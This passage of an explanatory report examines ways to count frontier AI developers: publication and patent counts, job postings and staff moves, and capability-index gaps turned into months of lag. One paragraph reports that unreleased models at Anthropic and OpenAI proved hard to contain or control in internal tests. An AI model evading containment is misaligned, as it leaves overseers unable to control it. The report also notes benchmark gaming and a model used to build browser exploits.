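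Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so they collected them from the company's website. A count based on OpenAlex alone would have missed Anthropic's research.

Anyone counting developers must decide whether to count subsidiaries separately from their parent companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), generally credits a subsidiary's work to its parent, according to ETO's *Documentation*. This suits a count of corporate groups but doesn't show Google DeepMind's work separately from the rest of Alphabet's. Cottier and colleagues kept DeepMind separate because it had long operated with considerable independence.

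Missing data can also be mistaken for a trend. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39 percent of AI publications from 2024, a jump it attributes to changes in the underlying data. The US share of publications fell by three percentage points that year, and the missing labels may explain some of that fall.

### Whole and fractional counting

Many papers have authors at several organisations. ETO gives the example of a paper with two authors at Microsoft, one at the University of Texas and one at the drug company Pfizer. There are several ways to share the credit:

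| Method | Microsoft | University of Texas | Pfizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fractional, by organisation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

ETO uses whole counting, while Strauss and colleagues use fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper among its authors. In their data, switching from whole to fractional counting lowers the output of five leading AI companies by 29 percent, from 2,157 papers to 1,527, and that of six American universities by 41 percent, from 6,104 to 3,578. The companies' output therefore rises from 35 to 43 percent of the universities' output.

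Fractional counting is better for calculating shares, because the credits add up to the number of papers. Whole counting makes more sense for spotting developers, because a regulator should want to know about any company that has helped write a paper on training a very large model, even if most of the authors work elsewhere.

### The biggest publishers

The *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* (PARAT), from CSET's ETO, brought together papers, patents and staff numbers for 691 companies. ETO closed it in May 2026, and the last version of the data dates from October 2025. The table shows the ten companies with the most AI papers over ten years, as of December 2024. The last column compares them with Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 12 developers that had trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP.

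| Company | AI papers | AI patents | On Epoch's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 11,213 | 4,387 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 10,706 | 4,146 | No |
| IBM | 7,978 | 9,135 | No |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 10,493 | No |
| Huawei | 4,892 | 4,813 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 4,316 | 2,164 | No |
| Amazon | 4,026 | 1,988 | No |
| Samsung | 3,534 | 7,228 | No |
| Intel | 3,038 | 2,191 | No |
| Meta | 3,032 | 1,072 | Yes |

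This top ten is a poor list of frontier developers. Only three of its members are on Epoch's list, so its precision is 30 percent and its coverage is 25 percent. Epoch's list has gaps too, and adding Alibaba to it would raise the precision to 40 percent, but the top ten would still omit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. PARAT also covered only companies its analysts had chosen, so it could not reveal a developer they had not thought of.

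Large industrial companies can publish many AI articles without training frontier models. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, State Grid, China's main electricity network company, has 1,834 AI articles, more than Baidu, Meta or Nvidia. Its articles average 10 citations, compared with 112 for Meta's, so filtering by citations would remove some such companies. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* finds that about a tenth of English-language AI papers concern medicine. It also names BMW and Honda among the most prolific corporate publishers on autonomy, a topic that includes self-driving cars.

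The mismatch is even larger across all sectors. Stanford HAI attributes 11.5 percent of 2024 AI papers with known affiliations to industry, but companies produced over 90 percent of notable models in 2025.

This problem already existed in 2023. OpenAI had the fewest publications of the 23 companies that Cottier and colleagues compared, yet it had carried out the largest known training run, for GPT-4. A study that selected companies by total citations would have excluded it. Anthropic was too new for the publication measures, even though its training run for Claude 2 would have been the third-largest to date by Epoch's estimate.

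Cottier and colleagues came much closer to identifying the leading developers of the time with a different measure. They listed the technical innovations used in the ten largest publicly documented language models and traced each one to the company that introduced it. Google's innovations had the most uses, followed by OpenAI's with about a third as many, then Meta's and DeepMind's. This measure depends on developers explaining how they built their models.

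### What the leading developers keep back

Companies' share of published research seems to have peaked several years ago. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to examine 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. The conferences grew tenfold over the whole period, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers from companies.

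Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar reversal by looking at which funders authors thank in their papers. The share of industry-funded papers at ten top conferences rose to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. They note that companies may be publishing elsewhere, and that OpenAI and Mistral mostly publish through their own channels.

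Other evidence suggests that companies are also holding work back. Strauss and colleagues found that leading companies' public research declined in 2023–24, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year included 19 from industry in 2022 but only six in 2024. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code.

Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental conference papers with both public code and public data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. Papers with industry authors have become relatively well documented since 2018. The researchers suggest that the papers companies still submit may be essentially academic, or may describe work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, these papers are a misleading sample of what the companies do.

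A developer can also publish few papers and still be very influential. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 64 papers on generative AI and Anthropic with 62, after dividing each paper among its authors. Yet each company's safety and reliability research has far more citations than that of any of the six universities. Both companies could have been identified by citations but not by paper counts, and only because the researchers had first collected papers from the companies' websites.

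Chinese developers often disclose more. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights and training procedures secret from GPT-3 onwards, while Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek and Meituan have also published the figures used to estimate compute for DeepSeek-V3 and LongCat-2.0, but OpenAI has not published such figures for GPT-5.

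Papers therefore fill some of the gaps in chip data about China. But they skew comparisons between countries, because an open laboratory publishes more than a secretive one of the same size.

### Patents

Counting AI patents also requires deciding which patents qualify. ETO does this by combining keywords with the classification codes that patent offices assign. It counts patents on the same invention in several countries as one.

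Delay is a bigger problem for patents than for papers. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing. Databases add further delays, and ETO warns that its latest three years of complete patent data are typically between three and six years old. A new developer could train several generations of models before its patents became visible. It may also prefer to keep its training methods secret, since a patent has to describe the invention and it would be hard to prove that a rival had copied a method inside the rival's own data centre.

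A large number of patents may reflect a company's filing policy more than its AI research. Local governments in China subsidized patents for years, and large companies in many countries collect patents to use in licensing negotiations and lawsuits. In PARAT, Tencent has more than twice as many AI patents as Alphabet, and Samsung and IBM also have far more than Alphabet.

Stanford HAI attributes 74 percent of the 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 to China and 12 percent to the United States. But among AI patents granted since 2010, American patents received 52 percent of the citations from later patents, and Chinese patents received 30 percent. This is consistent with many Chinese patents having little influence, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. China's share of grants was below 20 percent a decade ago, so its patents are newer on average and have had less time to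 collect citations. Patents from every country also tend to cite others from the same country.

### What papers still show well

Papers are much better evidence of what researchers are working on than of who has the strongest model. ETO counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with annual output growing almost tenfold. According to ETO's blog, CSET has built a classifier that predicts which groups of related papers will grow extremely fast over the next three years. A monitor could use such signals to decide which techniques to watch, even if the leading companies keep their own work on them secret.

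Author lists show who works together. Digital Science, for example, describes China as the Western world's leading collaborator on AI research, a connection that data on chips or training runs would not reveal.

Papers can also show the expertise inside a company that outsiders know little about. A white paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, studied DeepSeek's talent, starting from the 223 authors named on five of the company's papers.

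Researchers who use papers as an early warning of new developers have to track individual authors as well as organisations. Dario Amodei, an author of OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and many other OpenAI employees left to join it. A count by organisation would have shown no papers from Anthropic at that point, although its staff already had experience training some of the largest models.

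## Counting by hiring and staff

A developer can stop publishing papers, but it still has to recruit, and much of its recruiting happens in public. Outsiders have three main sources of information about this, and each measures something different:

- Career pages list the jobs a company is trying to fill, so they show its intended hires.
- Profiles on professional networks such as LinkedIn show who says they work at a company now. Analysts use them, along with headcounts from companies and the press, to estimate current staff.
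- Reports of named researchers changing jobs show where expertise is going.

Job adverts are informative because employers have to be specific to attract the right people. When Anthropic advertised for safety experts in July 2026, it named the exact harm that each would work on. A spokesperson said the company had to do this to recruit suitable candidates, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

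### Job adverts at the American labs

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied the job openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. The largest category at OpenAI and Anthropic was "go-to-market", which covers sales and related work, including technical staff who help customers use AI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
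|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | – | 12% | – | 7% |

If hiring follows these adverts, total headcount will increasingly reflect how many people a company employs to sell AI. Headcounts will also be harder to compare with Google DeepMind's, because Google's existing sales staff sell DeepMind's models and DeepMind advertises few sales jobs itself.

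The adverts are much more informative about strategy. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips. Anthropic had none, but was looking for engineers to oversee data centres that other firms would build and for three lawyers to negotiate data centre contracts. Both companies wanted people to work on reinforcement learning, including simulated settings in which models could practise tasks. Outsiders find this part of training especially hard to estimate, so even a hint is useful. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data. The other three companies had no jobs dedicated to this, probably because they outsource the work or recruit for it less openly.

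### What 1,604 Chinese postings showed

In June 2026 Wu and colleagues applied the same approach to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One ByteDance job advert sought an engineer to speed up its main system for running language models with Nvidia's CUDA software, which is strong evidence that ByteDance still used Nvidia chips. Another ByteDance advert gave priority to people who knew how to work with Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips.

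GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, which Wu and colleagues think is 10 to 100 times fewer than the labs' largest models have. Their best guess is that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the initial training of large models. An exception is Meituan, which was not among the six companies and used domestic chips for the initial training of LongCat-2.0.

The postings also showed that start-ups were planning their own data centres. MiniMax wanted engineers to help build them, and Moonshot wanted someone to coordinate its own computing centres with rented cloud capacity. DeepSeek advertised a data centre job in Inner Mongolia, which gives an analyst with satellite images a region to search.

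None of this revealed how many chips any of the companies had. Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that Chinese start-ups were renting computing power abroad and found none. That is weak evidence that they weren't renting any, because ByteDance's job adverts didn't reveal its known use of Oracle's cloud.

### Openings are a poor measure of size

OpenAI's 21 chip jobs made up 3 percent of its openings in March, so it had roughly 700 openings in total. That was about 15 times DeepSeek's 47, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's research effort was 15 times as large.

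Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single advert may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. Some employers advertise jobs they aren't ready to fill. Bernard's article for The Information, *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real*, describes a copywriter who answered an agency's advert. The agency told him to check back in two weeks, then to try again in the summer.

Even if every advert led to exactly one hire, the number of openings wouldn't show how fast a company was growing. The missing quantity is how long each job takes to fill:

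hires per year = open jobs ÷ average time to fill a job, in years

A company that keeps 700 jobs open hires 4,200 people a year if it fills each job in two months, but only 1,400 if it takes six. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a summary in dearhueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). Nobody could have worked out that plan from the number of jobs OpenAI listed, because the number doesn't show how quickly the company fills them.

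Job categories aren't standard either. TrueUp, a commercial job tracker, classes 12 percent of Anthropic's openings as sales and 6 percent as research, while Denain and Hutcheson's study classes 31 percent as go-to-market and 12 percent as research. The figures may come from different months, but much of the gap probably reflects how each source classifies technical staff who work with customers. A trend is meaningful only if the same people classify the jobs the same way throughout.

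### What a daily archive adds

Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. Companies usually delete old adverts, so researchers can't easily recover them later. A regular record shows when a new kind of job first appears, which teams are recruiting faster, and how long adverts stay up.

It also helps to distinguish the number of research openings from their share of all openings. If a company's openings double from 300 to 600 while research falls from 15 percent of them to 10 percent, research openings still rise from 45 to 60. A reader who saw only the percentages might think the company was losing interest in research.

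An archive still leaves some ambiguity. In *OpenAI hiring trends*, FirstIn, a small commercial service that also keeps a daily record, counted 749 open jobs at OpenAI on 21 August 2026 and 55 that had been "filled or pulled", but it couldn't tell which. One advert, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that jobs stay open for months because standards are high, pay is low or nobody accepts. OpenAI may instead leave the same advert up and hire many people through it, in which case an old advert could be a sign of steady growth.

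Epoch's archive covers two companies already on every list of frontier developers, so it can't be used to find new ones. Wu and colleagues also chose their six companies in advance. To discover an unknown developer, a monitor would have to search all employers' listings on job boards for rare skills, such as experience training a model across thousands of chips. Collecting job listings is now easy. For *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter writer had the coding agent Claude Code read three labs' career pages over a holiday.

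### Counting current staff

Reliable headcounts are scarce. Epoch AI's database had 40 staff records for seven companies in September 2025 (You, Croxton and colleagues, *AI Companies Documentation*, 2025) and 51 records for 11 companies by December 2026. Its revenue reports rose from 30 to 74 over the same period.

The records also differ in which staff they count. For a company that mainly develops AI, such as OpenAI, Epoch AI generally counts the whole workforce, including lawyers and recruiters. For Google it counts only the staff of Google DeepMind, which leaves out people elsewhere in Google who do many of the same supporting jobs.

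Headcounts also go out of date quickly at companies growing this fast. If OpenAI grew steadily towards its target of 8,000, a headcount from six months earlier would be almost a third too low. To compare revenue with staff numbers, Epoch AI assumes that each company has kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. Market research firms often give higher headcounts than the press does, but they don't publish their methods, so it is hard to know which figures are more accurate.

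Even an accurate headcount is a poor guide to a developer's scale. Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). A ranking by staff would put Anthropic below many ordinary software companies and Safe Superintelligence, which has a small visible staff, near the bottom.

Counting only technical staff works better. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to identify 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. It left out managers, sales staff and interns. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that this group had been growing by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI, 152 percent at Anthropic and 27 percent at Google DeepMind, which started from a much larger base. Zeki's total is probably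 too low because some researchers have little or no public profile.

### Researchers who leave to start something new

Zeki also compares arrivals with departures. Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios show which labs are attracting people, but they don't measure a lab's size, because 22 arrivals and one departure give the same ratio as 2,200 arrivals and 100 departures.

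Tracking where staff go when they leave a developer can help identify new ones. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Some of the other 40 percent started companies. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that many more researchers than usual were starting their own companies and bringing friends with them.

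David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, left to launch Ineffable Intelligence. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. These departures don't prove that either company will train a frontier model, but Ineffable could afford to try. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, which would cost roughly $120 million at about $1.70 an hour, the rental price implied by OpenAI's spending. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, enough to pay for the run even at three times that hourly price. A regulator would have good reason to write to a company with that much money and experience before it released anything.

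Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026), which software compiled from web pages, lists 33 moves by 31 researchers between January 2025 and 27 August 2026. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Two other reports from the same tool, on much the same question, list 19 moves (*Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025*) and 48 (*Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble*). All three are small samples of publicised moves, so they can't support precise claims about which lab is winning the competition for researchers.

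The list of 33 also leaves out anyone who joined an organisation other than the five labs, so it would have missed the founding of Ineffable and Discovery Loop, which a monitor needs to see. Keenable's *Frontier AI talent movement* uses a wider rule and includes Silver, Dean and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who all left for new labs.

New hires can take months to show up in staff counts. Google DeepMind prevents some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months after they leave, according to Fortune (2025), so a new developer could have agreed to hire someone long before the move became visible.

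Staff moves can also reverse quickly. Barret Zoph left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in early 2025 and returned in January 2026, along with other staff. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures from Thinking Machines had more to do with money than anything else. Large companies sometimes hire a start-up's whole team, as Nvidia did with Essential AI in June 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) separates such consolidation from individual defections between labs. Hiring away a whole team may remove a developer from the count even if its legal entity survives, whereas a defection leaves both labs in place.

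### Who is missing from the data

Companies often fill senior jobs through personal contacts without advertising them. *Method & limitations*, the notes to an analysis of 69 job adverts, warns that such data undercount the demand for senior people. Job adverts can also miss new projects. Denain and Hutcheson found no chip design jobs at Anthropic, but The Information has reported talks between Anthropic and Samsung about manufacturing a custom AI chip.

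People also update their profiles late or not at all. Someone who has left to found a secretive start-up may still appear to work for their old employer, so a count based on profiles would overstate the old lab's staff and miss the new lab.

Coverage is worse in China, where few engineers use Western professional networks. Chinese labs also recruit more people with little experience. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, against 5.5 at American labs. Part of this difference arises because they counted adverts with no stated requirement as zero, but the Chinese average was still only 3.4 years among adverts that gave a figure. Nearly 20 percent of the Chinese labs' engineering openings were for campus recruits. A monitor who tracks famous researchers will miss a team made up largely of recent graduates.

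Contractors distort comparisons of headcount between companies. Epoch AI tries to count only full-time, permanent staff, so it counts a data labeller on xAI's permanent payroll but not one who does the same work for OpenAI through an outside firm.

AI agents may further weaken the link between staff and research, since a lab can use more of them without advertising a job. Headcount growth would then understate the growth in research work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. The movements of a few senior people may remain informative for longer than headcount, because labs still compete intensely for researchers who can choose which ideas to pursue and run very large experiments.

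## Counting developers by how well their models perform

Test scores measure the results of AI development directly. A simple way to use them is to count every developer whose best model scores within a chosen distance of the best model in the world. This method needs a common scale because developers test their models on different benchmarks (standard sets of problems).

### Putting different tests on one scale

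No single benchmark lasts long. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks, using a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score is:

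expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability.

Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59 percent, while another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72 percent. Rearranging the formula gives each model's ability from its score *p*:

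*C* = *D* + ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ÷ α

This comes to about 150 for both models, so they are equally capable even though their raw scores are 13 percentage points apart.

Nobody knows the benchmarks' difficulties in advance, so Epoch estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. If some models have been tested on two benchmarks, Epoch can use their scores to tell which is harder. This lets it compare other models that have no benchmark in common. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to get a rating. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

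*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities and says it uses one mainly for simplicity. A highly specialised model can get a low rating even if it excels in its own field.

### How the count changes with distance

In the ECI data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. Taking each developer's best model gives these counts:

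| Distance from the leader | Developers counted | Added at this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 6 points | 4 | Moonshot, Google DeepMind |
| 7 points | 6 | Alibaba, SpaceXAI |
| 8 points | 8 | DeepSeek, Meta |
| 10 points | 8 | none |
| 15 points | 11 | Z.ai, Thinking Machines, MiniMax |
| 20 points | 13 | Nvidia, Mistral |

Widening the allowed distance from five points to eight quadruples the count. Moonshot misses the five-point limit by less than 0.2 points, which is small compared with the 90 percent interval for its Kimi K3 model, about five points wide. The count is steadier between eight and ten points because the next developer, Z.ai, is 10.5 points behind. It makes sense to try several distances and prefer one that falls in a similar gap between developers' scores.

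Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive. In Epoch's data from May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By September, Gemini was slightly behind, and the score of Meta's Muse Spark had fallen by 2.5 points.

The testing company Artificial Analysis has counted labs using a fixed threshold on its own index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that two labs had a model scoring above 50 in early June and six did by 17 July: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta. Google was missing, although it was within eight points of the leader on the ECI at the time. Artificial Analysis announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on a new version of the index by 28 October. A developer can drop out of this kind of count because it is between major releases,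 so a monitor might keep each name on the list for a year after it last qualified.

Revising an index can change which developers are counted, even when the models being compared stay the same. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 54 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60. After a revision in June, the same models scored 43 and 55, widening the gap from six points to 12. A rule of "within ten points of GPT-5.5" would have included Moonshot before the revision and excluded it afterward.

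### Turning a gap into months

A gap is easier to understand as a lag, the time since the leader was where the trailing developer is now. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rough conversion is:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ 14

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it scored 5.15 points below Claude Fable 5, which is equivalent to a lag of 4.4 months. Release dates give the same lag, since GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to exceed K3's score, came out on 5 March. At this rate, a ten-point rule includes developers up to about nine months behind.

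Epoch AI used the second method to measure the lag of open-weight models. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with the record of past leaders, and found an average lag of four months. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the samples. This favors open models, because one that was probably still behind could count as having caught up. Requiring the open model to have the higher central score raises the lag to six months. That is closer to the lag implied by the average gap of eight points, which is about seven months at the usual rate of improvement.

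The choice of index matters just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and matches Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, a closed model passed GLM-5.2's score in November 2025, seven months before GLM-5.2 was released.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its best models private, and the American start-up Thinking Machines publishes weights. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A percentage gap can shrink even if Chinese models stay six months behind American ones, because the test may be running out of hard questions. For example, a result of 70 against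 80 may become 90 against 95.

The lag may also be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, still-maturing domestic chips, and a crackdown on distillation.

SemiAnalysis finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a generation halves with each generation. Yet Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in 2023–25 to four in 2026. Both can be right, because SemiAnalysis measures how long open models take to match a fixed model, while Epoch compares them with leading models that keep improving.

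### The lag in cybersecurity

Open-weight models can be further behind closed models in particular skills than they are overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found somewhat shorter lags for two earlier open-weight models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the most cyber-capable models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but well below the strongest closed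 American models.

A model half a year behind the leaders can still do harm. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The model succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. If the leaders pulled further ahead, a relative count might drop its developer, Z.ai, but the attacks would still work. A regulator concerned about this kind of harm also needs a threshold set at a fixed level of capability.

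### DeepSeek and other efficient developers

Counting by performance identifies developers that get unusually good results from limited computing power. When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, only OpenAI had a better model on the ECI. R1 scored 139.7, three points behind OpenAI's o1 and more than four ahead of anything from Google or Anthropic. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model with a third of the 10^25 FLOP needed to qualify for a list of very large models.

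The contrast was even sharper by the end of that year. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5 and xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4, although Grok 4 used an estimated 120 times as much training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and DeepSeek released its model five months later, so it could learn from methods other developers had published by then. The ratio therefore exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency advantage, but a ranking by compute would still have placed DeepSeek far too low. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is just under the threshold, at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

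Like DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were within ten points of the leader in September 2026, and none of the three is on Epoch's list of 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP. But performance data can only rank developers whose models have been tested widely enough. ByteDance is on Epoch's list but has no score in the September ECI data. Meituan has no score there either, although its LongCat-2.5 later came close to the leading American models on several benchmarks.

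### When scores mislead

A developer can train a model on problems similar to those in a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its ability. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Their models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so the lags above are probably underestimates. Developers may also publish only flattering results, so Epoch runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards.

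A single benchmark can be especially misleading. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. But on ExploitBench, which tests building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, so anyone who ranked cyber developers by CyberGym alone would have put Z.ai first.

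When a benchmark saturates, developers look closer together than they are. On ARC-AGI, the ECI formula predicts a score of 48 percent for a model with an ability of 145 and 72 percent for one at 150. For models at 165 and 170, it predicts about 98 and 99 percent. The gap in ability is still five points, but the scores are almost equal, so a count of everyone within a few percentage points of the leader would include both models' developers. Adding harder benchmarks fixes this only until they saturate too.

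A good score also doesn't show who trained the underlying model. In July 2023, two days after Meta released Llama 2, Stability AI released a further-trained version called Stable Beluga 2. It scores three points higher than the original on the ECI, so a performance ranking would have put Stability AI ahead of Meta, which had done nearly all the training. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, launched in October 2026, came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding index, but this doesn't make GitHub a frontier developer, because Copilot Fusion passes work between models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

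A developer that distills another developer's stronger model is harder to classify, because it does train a model of its own. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities should count it, since a distilled model can do just as much harm. Someone studying a race might not, because a developer that relies on distillation will struggle to overtake the other developer and could quickly fall behind if it lost access to the stronger model.

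### Models that outsiders can't test

The largest gap in performance data is the models that developers have not released. Epoch AI notes that leading closed labs may hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its benchmark data include one such system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which is marked "unreleased" and has no ECI score.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The November report gave no scores to show the size of the gap, but even a modest gap would change the count. Suppose that in September Anthropic had an internal model five points better than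 Claude Fable 5, a lead equal to about four months' progress. If nobody else had an unreleased model, the ten-point rule would have counted two developers instead of eight.

If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their best models internal, other developers would appear to be catching up on public scores, though the real gap might be growing. Companies that have released nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, have no score. Outsiders would have to judge unreleased models from leaks and voluntary statements, except where the law requires a report.

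### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has suggested a measure that developers could use on unreleased models. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For each token, let *p* be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better.

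*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, records how well the company's base models predicted its own code, measured as loss, the logarithm of perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimates that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Eight days after OpenAI's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and that the idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity could also help with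 counting developers, because an inspector could give them all the same unpublished text and compare their internal models without anyone releasing them. The inspector would have to measure prediction per character, since developers divide text into tokens differently.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limits on perplexity would push labs to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making its base model better at predicting text.

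DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, yet R1 scores 6.6 points higher on the ECI than the original V3, a gap equal to almost six months of progress at the frontier. Ranking by the perplexity of base models would have ranked them equally. An outsider could still use perplexity to discover that a developer has a much stronger base model than any it has released, provided the test uses text the developer has never seen.

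## Legal registers and mandatory reporting

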